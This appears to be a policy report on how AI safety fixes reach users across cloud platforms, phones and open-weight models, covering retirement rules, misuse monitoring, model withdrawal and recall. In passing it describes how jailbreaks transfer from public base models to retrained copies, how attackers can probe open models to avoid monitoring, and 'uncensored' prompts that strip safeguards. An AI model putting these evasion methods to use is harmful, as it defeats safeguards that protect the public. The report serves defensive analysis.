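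Retrained copies can last even longer. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026, but customers who had retrained that version can keep using their copies until 1 October 2027, 18 months later. They have to repeat the retraining to move to a newer version.

Bedrock's retirement rules depend on when a model launched. Models launched before 7 September 2026 stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists that model's end of life as no sooner than 9 June 2027, after a "legacy" period of at least six months. AWS would have to start that period by about 9 December 2026 to retire Fable 5 on the earliest possible date.

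For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a legacy period of six months or 45 days. New customers can't adopt a model during this period, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. AWS doesn't automatically move customers to a replacement. When the model reaches its end of life, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer.

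Google Cloud announces a retirement date for a Gemini model once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date. Customers can use an alias that moves to the latest stable version, but the aliases Google lists stay within one generation, so an app that uses the Gemini 2.5 Pro alias won't switch to Gemini 3 by itself. Google Cloud can also postpone a retirement. In September 2026, it moved the date for one Gemini 2.5 image model from October 2026 to March 2027.

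| Platform | How long a version lasts | Who moves the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, launched before 7 September 2026 | At least 12 months | The customer |
| Bedrock, launched since then | Until a date set for each model, after 45 days' or 6 months' notice | The customer |
| Microsoft Foundry | Usually 18 months | Microsoft or the customer, depending on the deployment and its settings |
| Google Cloud's Gemini models | Until a date announced after the next stable version appears | The customer, unless an alias does it |

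These rules don't cover every model on each platform. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that Google also offers Claude in two forms. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the one Anthropic manages, and Google sets the dates for the one it manages.

When only new weights can repair a flaw, old versions can matter much more than a slow cloud. Suppose a cloud takes 10 days to offer the corrected weights, customers responsible for 80% of use then switch immediately, and the other 20% keep the old version for the rest of the year. Using the measure of total exposure, in which one unit is a day with nobody protected, the year's total is

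$$10 + 0.2 \times 355 = 81 \text{ days}$$

The total would fall to 77 if the cloud took 5 days instead of 10, and to 45.5 if only 10% of use stayed on the old version. These numbers are invented, but the cloud's delay would have to be very long to outweigh a year of pinned versions.

A platform can also end a version early. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model with shortened notice, called an "emergency retirement", if it has security or compliance problems. On Bedrock, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, which include exceptions for safety. Platforms will probably save early retirement for serious cases, because it breaks any app that isn't ready for the replacement.

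### Whether a new classifier covers an old version

A platform can add a classifier without replacing the version a customer has chosen. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a new classifier, and AWS still sells the model under the same name and lists the same June launch date. Bedrock customers therefore seem to have received the classifier without choosing a new version.

However, the retirement rules on Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud don't guarantee this in general. Microsoft comes closest to addressing the question by telling customers that after a model leaves preview, security patches to the software that runs it "don't affect outputs". A stricter safety filter would affect some outputs by blocking answers, so it is unclear whether customers on an old version should expect new filters.

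App makers may also have to update their apps when a classifier becomes stricter. AWS warns that Fable 5 refuses substantially more requests than earlier Claude models, and tells customers to write software that treats refusals as normal responses. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS described a system in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. Foundry doesn't support this automatic switching on the server, so app makers there have to program it themselves. The block protects the public immediately, but legitimate users may get error messages until the app maker updates the app.

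### Who watches for misuse on a partner's cloud

Developers can't fix a jailbreak they don't know about, and on a partner's cloud they may not see the conversations that would reveal it. Before Fable 5, customers' prompts on Bedrock stayed within AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise gave the company no access to what customers entered or received on Bedrock or on Google's Vertex AI.

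Anthropic made an exception for Covered Models, whose abilities have advanced enough to create "elevated risk if misused". The first were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the group now includes their successors. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days by default on every platform, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. In June, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send this data to Anthropic, whose terms also required human review.

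AWS has since stopped sending the data, according to its *Data retention*, which now describes the sharing setting as a legacy option. AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and checks them with automated systems, and its own staff may review any that a classifier flags. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* confirms that the stored material doesn't go to the developer. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic.

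Anthropic can observe misuse more directly on Foundry than on Bedrock. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation with a model hosted on Microsoft's infrastructure, the content stays there but Anthropic may review it. The people who train Anthropic's classifiers can therefore learn about a new jailbreak on Foundry without going through another company. On Bedrock, AWS's reviewers would have to recognise that the technique was new and tell Anthropic about it without handing over the customer's data.

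That could delay the start of work on a fix, and a measurement of how fast the finished fix spreads would not include this delay. But a partner can also help find flaws. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass and told Anthropic about it.

Many business customers objected even to temporary storage. Banks and hospitals have legal duties about who may see their data, and giving another company access can mean rewriting contracts. After these customers raised concerns, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn.

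The system lets a customer store conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring scans a rolling window of this traffic for stolen passwords and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons. It sends warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says no human review by Anthropic is required.

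This should work well if a criminal has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to stop the criminal and can cancel the login. It may work less well for improving the model's defences. If the criminal used a new jailbreak, the bank could close the case without telling Anthropic how the jailbreak worked, and other customers would remain exposed. Anthropic could reduce this risk by asking customers to report the technique with private data removed.

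Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data stored. On Bedrock, this exemption ends on 31 December 2026. Anthropic also lets some products built on Claude extend the exemption to their own business customers. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, so a new classifier can protect against a known jailbreak. Attacks spread across many sessions are harder to detect without stored data. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it.

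### When a fix reaches one product and not another

App makers add another layer between the developer and the user. The host may receive thousands of people's requests through a single account, so if one of them is misusing the model, the host can't easily ban that person without cutting off the app. Since 11 November 2026, Google has let app makers and resellers attach an anonymous identifier for each user to requests to its Gemini models. If they do, Google can trace a violation to one user and avoid acting against the whole app.

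OpenAI took the broader approach with FoloToy, which sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual topics. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear while it reviewed its safeguards. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month, and Futurism reported that OpenAI had restored the company's access.

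OpenAI could cut off FoloToy without waiting for anyone to update a toy, because FoloToy's bear needed a remote model to hold a conversation. But only FoloToy could rewrite its instructions or make the bear suitable for a young child. A suspension also doesn't guarantee that a product already in people's homes will become safer, because the app maker can replace the lost model with another company's.

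A fix can miss some users even when one company controls both the model and the app. In early January 2026, people were using Grok on X to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI, which owned both Grok and X, limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, but people could still use them for free in Grok's separate app and on its website.

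On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Guardian then found that the standalone web version of Grok would still turn photographs of fully clothed real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, so anyone refused on X could use the website instead. xAI didn't have to wait for a partner, so the gap came from its own choices or engineering.

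The restriction on X still gave the victims some protection, because Grok's X account had posted its pictures publicly and made abuse very easy. But the company needed to apply the restriction to every version of Grok.

### Outside hosts of open models

Cloud companies also run open-weight models for customers who don't want to manage their own machines, which makes the cloud company responsible for installing new weights. On 16 November 2026, Google added an updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash whose name ends in "1017". If that stands for 17 October, the update took 30 days to reach Google's platform. The update improved the model's abilities and wasn't described as a safety fix, so the delay is only a hint of how long a safety fix might take. Google also listed the update under a separate name, so customers using the older name would have to switch to get it.

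A host may not serve exactly the model its developer published. Hosts often store the weights with less precise numbers to save memory, or run them with different software. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such differences from the answers alone. They collected a host's answers to many prompts, several per prompt, did the same with a reference copy of the weights, and tested whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. In the summer of 2024 they checked 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's weights.

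A measurable difference isn't necessarily dangerous, and some may have been too small for users to notice. But a developer's safety tests apply only to the weights it published, so a host that compresses them could weaken a correction without knowing it. Testers could use the same method to check whether a host has installed a patch, by comparing the host's answers with those of both the old and new weights and focusing on prompts whose answers the patch was meant to change.

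Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier, released in 2025, sends the same requests to outside hosts and to Moonshot's own API. It compares how often the model calls a tool, such as web search, and whether those calls are in a valid format. Moonshot found marked differences between hosts and published the results, which gives hosts a commercial reason to fix their errors. The verifier tests reliability, not safety, but Moonshot could add harmful requests and compare refusals in the same way.

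### Models built into phones and apps

Models on users' devices depend most heavily on updates, and some are already on hundreds of millions of phones. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found 320 model files on a simulated iPhone running iOS 26.1. Most are small models that do narrow tasks, such as sorting text messages, recognising sounds or predicting when the phone will finish charging. These small models have flaws that matter to the phone's owner, although they can't help anyone plan a cyberattack.

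The researchers wrote ten phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or payment details. Apple's text-message classifiers labelled eight or nine of them "transactional", the category for routine business messages. Adding invisible characters to messages changed the Indian English classifier's answer in 13 of 20 cases. The tests were small and didn't show where a phone would finally have put each message. The researchers didn't report these two results to Apple, so the results don't show how fast Apple fixes such flaws.

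Apple delivers models in three ways. Some are part of the operating system and change only when the owner installs a new version. Apple can send others as separate packages, which it also uses to compare variants. Phones download the rest when needed. A fix to a built-in model could therefore wait for a full system update, while a fix to a downloaded model could arrive sooner.

Old models also stay in use. Four of the six text-message filter files that Agyemang and colleagues took from an iPhone X running iOS 16 were identical to files in iOS 26, three major versions later. Apple may have left them unchanged because they work well. But a flaw in one of those files would affect both versions, and Apple would have to issue a separate update for the iPhone X, which can't install anything newer than iOS 16.

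All 22 model files of one type on the iPad exactly matched their iPhone versions, so Apple could train one correction for both, but each device would still have to receive it. An independent app maker that puts an open-weight model inside its app has a similar problem, because it must release a new version and wait for people to install it.

### What platforms could publish

Nobody has published a measurement of how long a safety fix takes to get from an AI developer to a partner's customers. The retirement rules show how long customers may keep an old version, but not how many customers keep one. Researchers studying phone updates could collect version numbers from thousands of devices, but an outsider can't see which model version a bank's software is using on Bedrock.

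The platforms already have most of the information needed to measure the delay. Every request names a model, and the platform knows when it installed a new classifier or set of weights. For each important fix, a developer could publish when it was ready, and each partner could publish when it took effect in each region. Separate dates are needed because Microsoft upgrades regions one after another, and because some ways of reaching Fable 5 on Bedrock failed on the day it returned while others worked.

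Each platform could then publish the share of requests that the fix covered after 1, 7, 30 and 90 days. Percentages would reveal less about its business than request counts or customer names. The platform should report pinned versions and retrained copies separately, since a good overall figure could hide a small group that never updates. It should also separate customers who can't get the fix yet from those who have chosen to wait, because the platform has to solve the first problem and the customer has to solve the second.

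An outside tester could check part of this without the platforms' logs by buying access to the same model through Anthropic, Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud, then sending each one a jailbreak that Anthropic had recently fixed. Daily tests would show when the jailbreak stopped working on each service. The tester would need permission, since the platforms might otherwise ban its accounts, and the results wouldn't show how many customers were still using older versions. But even a few such tests would give the first direct comparison between AI platforms and phone carriers.

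## Whether fixes reach open-weight users, and whether weights can be withdrawn

Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model, unlike the host of a closed one, cannot guarantee that a fix will reach everyone. Anyone with a copy has to hear about the fix, check whether their version needs it and install a new file, which can be hundreds of gigabytes for the largest models.

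Nobody appears to have followed a safety fix for an open model through all these steps and counted the copies it reached. Studies of some of the individual steps suggest that many users would not get the fix.

### Finding out that a fix exists

There is often no fix for users to find. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and from linked projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a sample of 753, they identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Solutions were scarce and often indirect for problems in the models themselves or their data, such as harmful output or leaked private information. The sample covers only public discussions, so developers could have made other repairs without mentioning them.

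A developer that corrects its weights can replace the old file under the same name or publish the new one under a different name. Replacing the file is the closest thing open models have to an automatic update, because Hugging Face's own software normally checks for a newer file when a program loads a model by name. The program can then receive the fix without its owner doing anything. But someone who saved the file to their own disk is not notified of the change. If the developer uses a new name, nobody receives the fix automatically, and users have to notice the new model among many others. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026.

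A model's name and documentation often don't show what has changed. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. About 41% of changes to weight files appeared neither in the version in the model's name nor in its documentation. Most of these changes were probably not safety repairs, but a user looking for a repair could miss it for the same reason.

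Version numbers don't help much either. In ordinary software, a move from version 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 conventionally means a small repair that should be safe to install. Ajibode and colleagues found that model releases numbered as major versions averaged 31 changes and those numbered as minor versions averaged 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. A hospital therefore can't tell from the number whether a new version is a small correction or a different model that it would have to test from scratch.

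Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the finished weights on Hugging Face. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models, which included 904 variants. Changes on GitHub took an average of about 16 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some fixes never appeared there. In the most common pattern, which accounted for 39% of families, the two sites were mostly active at different times, and often one continued while the other fell idle.

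The developer of one Indonesian language model, for example, created its Hugging Face page on 23 June 2020 and did not change it until 22 September, despite making many updates on GitHub in July and August. Only a few of those updates then reached Hugging Face. The study matched the timing of changes and did not trace individual fixes, so the 16-day figure is not the delay for a typical fix. The researchers think the true gap is larger.

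Android phones display the date of their latest security fixes. If open-weight model files included a similar date for safety fixes, the program running the model could check for a newer version and warn the user. Users would still have to choose to install the fix, but they would not have to search for it.

### Old versions that people still download and run

Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 of the leading open language models in *The ATOM Report*. Their totals for 23 May 2026 include several pairs of models in which one is an update of the other.

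| Older version | Downloads | Newer version | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 31.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.2 million |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.0 million | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million |

Running totals favour older models because people have had longer to download them. By that date R1 had been available for 16 months and its update for 12, so R1 averaged about 1.5 million downloads a month and the update about 0.7 million. R1's figure includes the surge at its launch, but the difference is still large. The Llama pair shows that many users can move to a new version. The newer versions were all general upgrades, so the table gives only a rough idea of how people would respond to an urgent safety fix.

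Download counts also don't measure use, because automated tests may download the same small model thousands of times, while a large company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Lambert and Brand therefore looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosted models. Among the ten most-used open models each month, Meta's share of the text processed fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Customers who rent a model by the request can switch by changing a line of code, and OpenRouter's customers evidently switched away from Meta's models.

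People who run models on their own machines seem to move more slowly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search of the internet for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open models locally. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of them were in China.

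Llama was the most common family on these servers, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the order stayed the same however the researchers counted. Google had released Gemma 3 in March 2025, early in the survey. The family labels are broad (Ollama also files Qwen2.5 under Qwen2), so the ranking doesn't show exactly how old each copy was. But Llama led on self-hosted servers in the same year it dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten.

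A campaign to warn these owners could focus on the core of about 23,000 servers that produced 76% of the observations. More than a third of the 175,108 servers appeared only once. Large cloud companies hosted about a third of all the servers, and they can contact a customer or disable a machine. Another third were on home or telecom networks, where usually nobody has that power. SentinelLABS could not identify the network type for up to 19% of servers, and concluded that no central action could switch off all the servers.

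Few of the owners showed signs of wanting an unsafe model. At least 201 servers, about one in 900, ran a standard "uncensored" prompt that removes safeguards. The true number must be higher because the scan could detect only some prompts. But most of the other servers may have been neglected machines whose owners would accept an automatic fix.

Most people who run models at home use compressed versions, and 48% of the servers had at least one model in the same compressed format. After a developer corrects the original weights, someone must also compress them again and publish the result before these users can install the fix. Because use is concentrated on a few models and formats, that would at least be a small job.

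Computers left open to the internet are an unusual sample, since careful owners would have closed them, and the survey did not record whether anyone updated a model. A repeat survey could detect updates because Ollama servers list a digest for each model, a short code that changes if the file changes. Researchers could scan before a developer publishes a fix and again 7, 30 and 90 days afterward, then count how many servers had the new file. This would directly estimate F(t), the share of use that a fix has reached after t days, for at least one group of open-weight users.

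### Flaws that pass to derived models

Fixing a base model doesn't change the models that other people have built from it. The 52,227 models in the 2024 study by Ajibode and colleagues came from only 299 base models. The concentration may have grown since. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new derived models in February 2026 were built on Alibaba's Qwen family.

Derived models can inherit the base model's jailbreaks. Tan, Wen and colleagues tested this in *One Leak Away* (2025) with a program that builds jailbreaks automatically by making small changes to a harmful request, using the model's internal calculations to choose the changes that bring it closest to complying. They built jailbreaks on several public models and tried them on five retrained versions of each. A jailbreak worked significantly better on versions of the model it was built on than on versions of unrelated models.

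If a company retrains an open model for its own product and keeps the result private, an attacker can still develop jailbreaks on the public base model, where nobody sees the failed attempts, and use only the finished ones on the product. Tan and colleagues also found signals inside the base model that predict which jailbreaks will carry over to the retrained version. They used these signals to build stronger attacks, and then a defence that the company can add to its own version without waiting for a new base model.

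If the base model's developer publishes a correction, the company has to repeat its retraining from the corrected weights. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support a large share of applications, one unresolved flaw can cause many of those applications to fail in the same way.

The developer may not know whom to warn. Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing a model's ancestry, including hidden marks in the weights and searchable maps of public models. A determined person can defeat these methods, but someone who would welcome a warning has no reason to try. But the methods work best on public models, and a private version inside a company's product would not appear on these maps.

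### Attempts to withdraw a model

Some companies have tried to withdraw a model instead of correcting it. The best-known attempt followed the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that shared copies, including GitHub. By mid-March, programmers had a compressed version running on an ordinary laptop. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

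Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 much sooner but still lost control of it. They published it on 15 April 2024 and removed it within about a day, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon posted copies on Hugging Face. Microsoft had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so it had no obvious legal ground for demanding that people delete their copies.

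The company Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the public image collection used in its training included links to child sexual abuse material. They recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without giving a reason. By then, people had been building other models from it for almost two years. Programs that downloaded it from Runway's page stopped working until their owners switched them to copies that other users had posted.

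On 30 October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. Developers could still use it through Google's API, and the weights stayed available for download. Removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sensible response if the problem was members of the public mistaking a developers' tool for a reference work, but it did not correct the model itself.

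### What removal still achieves

The WizardLM-2 case shows that people can copy a model even if it is available for only a day. But removing a model from the main download site reduces how many people get it, and Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual offenders. Someone who wants to try a model will usually look on Hugging Face first. If the official page is gone, they have to find a copy elsewhere and trust that nobody has tampered with it, and many won't bother.

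The effect of removing a model depends heavily on timing. Suppose people download 100,000 copies a month, and removal would cut downloads by 90%. If the developer removes the model after one month, there will be 220,000 copies a year later instead of 1.3 million, a reduction of 83%. If the developer waits until there are a million copies, there will be 1.12 million a year later instead of 2.2 million, a reduction of 49%. Neither removal would stop a determined attacker, who needs just one copy.

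Download sites can also remove versions that people have modified for harmful purposes. Tse and colleagues see these sites and the companies that run open models for customers as the main remaining places to control access after release. They add that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, so a site can't rely on that version's page to show what the original developer prohibited.

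When a developer has a corrected file, replacing the old one is usually better than deleting it. The programs that broke when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still downloading the model from the official address, so a corrected file there would have reached many of them. Because Runway deleted it, their owners turned to copies of the old model. A developer without a correction could at least leave the page up with a warning, because people who find the model elsewhere may never see one.

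### Licences and the power to order a recall

Some developers have tried to use licences to make users update. When Google released Gemma in February 2024, its terms required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma" (Willison, 2024). Willison found nearly the same requirement in the licence for Stable Diffusion and in BigScience's Open RAIL-M, which allows free use of a model but prohibits certain harmful applications.

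Willison disliked the clause because one of the main benefits of running your own model is that nobody can change it and break your tested prompts. His objection is sound for general upgrades, but a narrower clause could cover only safety fixes and give users a few months to test them. "Reasonable efforts" is also vague, since a hospital that tried the new version and found it worse at reading medical notes could argue that it had made the effort. A developer that can't see which version the hospital runs would struggle to enforce either the original clause or a narrower one.

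Google has since dropped the requirement. Its *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, keep only the statement that Google may update the models. Google still reserves a right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise", although it has no obvious way to reach a file on an offline laptop. If Google ends the agreement because a user has broken it, the user must delete every copy of the model and of anything derived from it. A large company would probably comply because it could be sued, but an anonymous person using Gemma to write scam messages probably would not.

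Google lacks even these powers over Gemma 4, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence without the additional terms, as Willison noted in June 2026. This makes the model easier for businesses to adopt, but Google gives up the contractual right to make them delete it.

Governments can go further than a licence. The current text of Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 93*) lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also ask for safety measures if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments offered in those talks binding. A separate article allows fines of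 up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request.

The EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which aims to return existing copies, disable them or take them out of service. It defines both terms for AI systems, meaning finished products, but the distinction is also useful for models. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw and recall it by cutting off European users. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by deleting the official page, but can't recall it because other people control the copies, so the developer can only ask them to stop using the model.

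Article 93 also applies only to providers, which excludes a clinic that just runs a downloaded copy. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission might therefore have to send separate requests to many companies over one flaw. The power should work reasonably well against new downloads and large businesses that want to obey the law, but people who intend to misuse a model would have little reason to comply.

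### Whether open models make patches pointless

If a patch stops a closed model from doing something that the strongest open model can also do, a determined attacker can switch to the open model. The value of the patch therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Estimates of the lag vary with the method and the date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at less than one year on prominent benchmarks, based partly on a 39-benchmark index from the research group Epoch AI that showed a gap of about a year. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026, and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched a closed model that was about five months older. None of these estimates is specific to biological weapons, where the gap could be different.

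A simple calculation shows how much the length of the lag matters. Let L be the number of days between the release of a hosted model and the arrival of an equally capable open one. Someone finds a jailbreak a days after the hosted model's release, and the developer takes D days to fix it. The fix then keeps the capability from a determined attacker for

$$G = \max(0,\; L - a - D)$$

days, provided that nobody finds another way past the safeguards. The table gives G for a jailbreak that someone finds 60 days after release.

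| Lag of open models | Fix takes 14 days | Fix takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0 | 0 |
| 120 days | 46 | 0 |
| 210 days | 136 | 90 |
| 365 days | 291 | 245 |

Suppose a repair starts 60 days into the lag before the open model arrives. If the lag is a year, a repair that takes 60 days is useful for about eight months. If the lag is 120 days, the same repair is finished just as the open model arrives, so it gains nothing against this attacker. Cutting the repair time to 14 days would make it useful for 46 days. A shorter lag therefore makes each patch useful for less time, but it also leaves less room for delay.

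The calculation assumes that every attacker switches as soon as an open model is good enough. Some people who misuse AI will stay with the chatbot they know. If a share w of them would never switch, the fix continues to stop that share after the open model arrives. For a hosted model that stays in service for T days, and a fix that is ready before the open model appears, the total benefit is

$$B = (L - a - D) + w\,(T - L)$$

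where one unit is a day on which the fix stops everyone who would have used the jailbreak. Take a 14-day repair and a model that stays in service for a year. If everyone switches, reducing the lag from 365 days to 120 cuts the benefit from 291 to 46, a fall of 84%. If half of them never switch, it falls only to 168.5, or by 42%. Nobody has measured w. OpenAI's investigators found many people using several companies' models together, which suggests that the more serious offenders do switch.

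Switching to an open model may also be harder than the benchmarks suggest. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and the most common size on the exposed Ollama servers was 8 to 14 billion. The open models that rival leading hosted systems are much larger, and Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. An attacker could rent the computing power, but the cloud company might notice the misuse and close the account. For someone limited to a home computer, the open models they can run lag behind hosted systems by more than the published estimates.

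Open models can also undermine fixes to closed ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, because monitoring makes it riskier to search the closed models directly. A company that publishes a small model related to its hosted one could therefore give attackers a way to develop attacks without being monitored.

Open models usually lag behind the newest closed ones. If a company releases a stronger model every three months and open models take five months to match each one, the company always has at least one model whose jailbreaks give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The company should fix that model's jailbreaks first. A jailbreak for writing malicious code matters much less on a two-year-old model, because better open models can do the same job.

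The lag is irrelevant when the flaw harms the person using the model, so a company should correct such flaws in every version that people still use.

### What well-meaning users can do themselves

As supporters of open weights point out, a clinic that runs an open model doesn't have to wait for the developer to fix a flaw. It can retrain its own copy or put a filter in front of it, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a safety classifier that anyone can download.

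A filter is often the better choice. If the clinic discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, it can block questions about that combination the same afternoon and refer staff to a pharmacist, without repeating the retraining it did on its own records. It can also decide how cautious the filter should be, while customers of a hosted service have to accept the provider's choice. Unlike a retrained copy, the filter could also protect other clinics that use different models.

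Tse and colleagues agree that such filters prevent accidental misuse, discourage unskilled offenders and give app makers a starting point for their own protections. Anyone with the weights can switch the filter off, but that hardly matters for a flaw that the clinic wants to fix.

The clinic still has to discover the problem and find someone with the time and skill to do the work. It sees only its own conversations, while the developer of a popular hosted model can learn from millions. A hospital group with a software team could probably manage, but a family doctor running a model on an office computer probably could not. Many operators of the exposed Ollama servers let strangers use them without a password, so they seem unlikely to have installed and maintained a safety filter.

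The makers of programs such as Ollama could take on much of this work. They could include a filter that is on by default, update it regularly, and show a warning when a model's developer publishes a safety fix. A few software teams would then do what thousands of owners now have to do separately. Attackers and owners who prefer the old behaviour could still turn the filter off.
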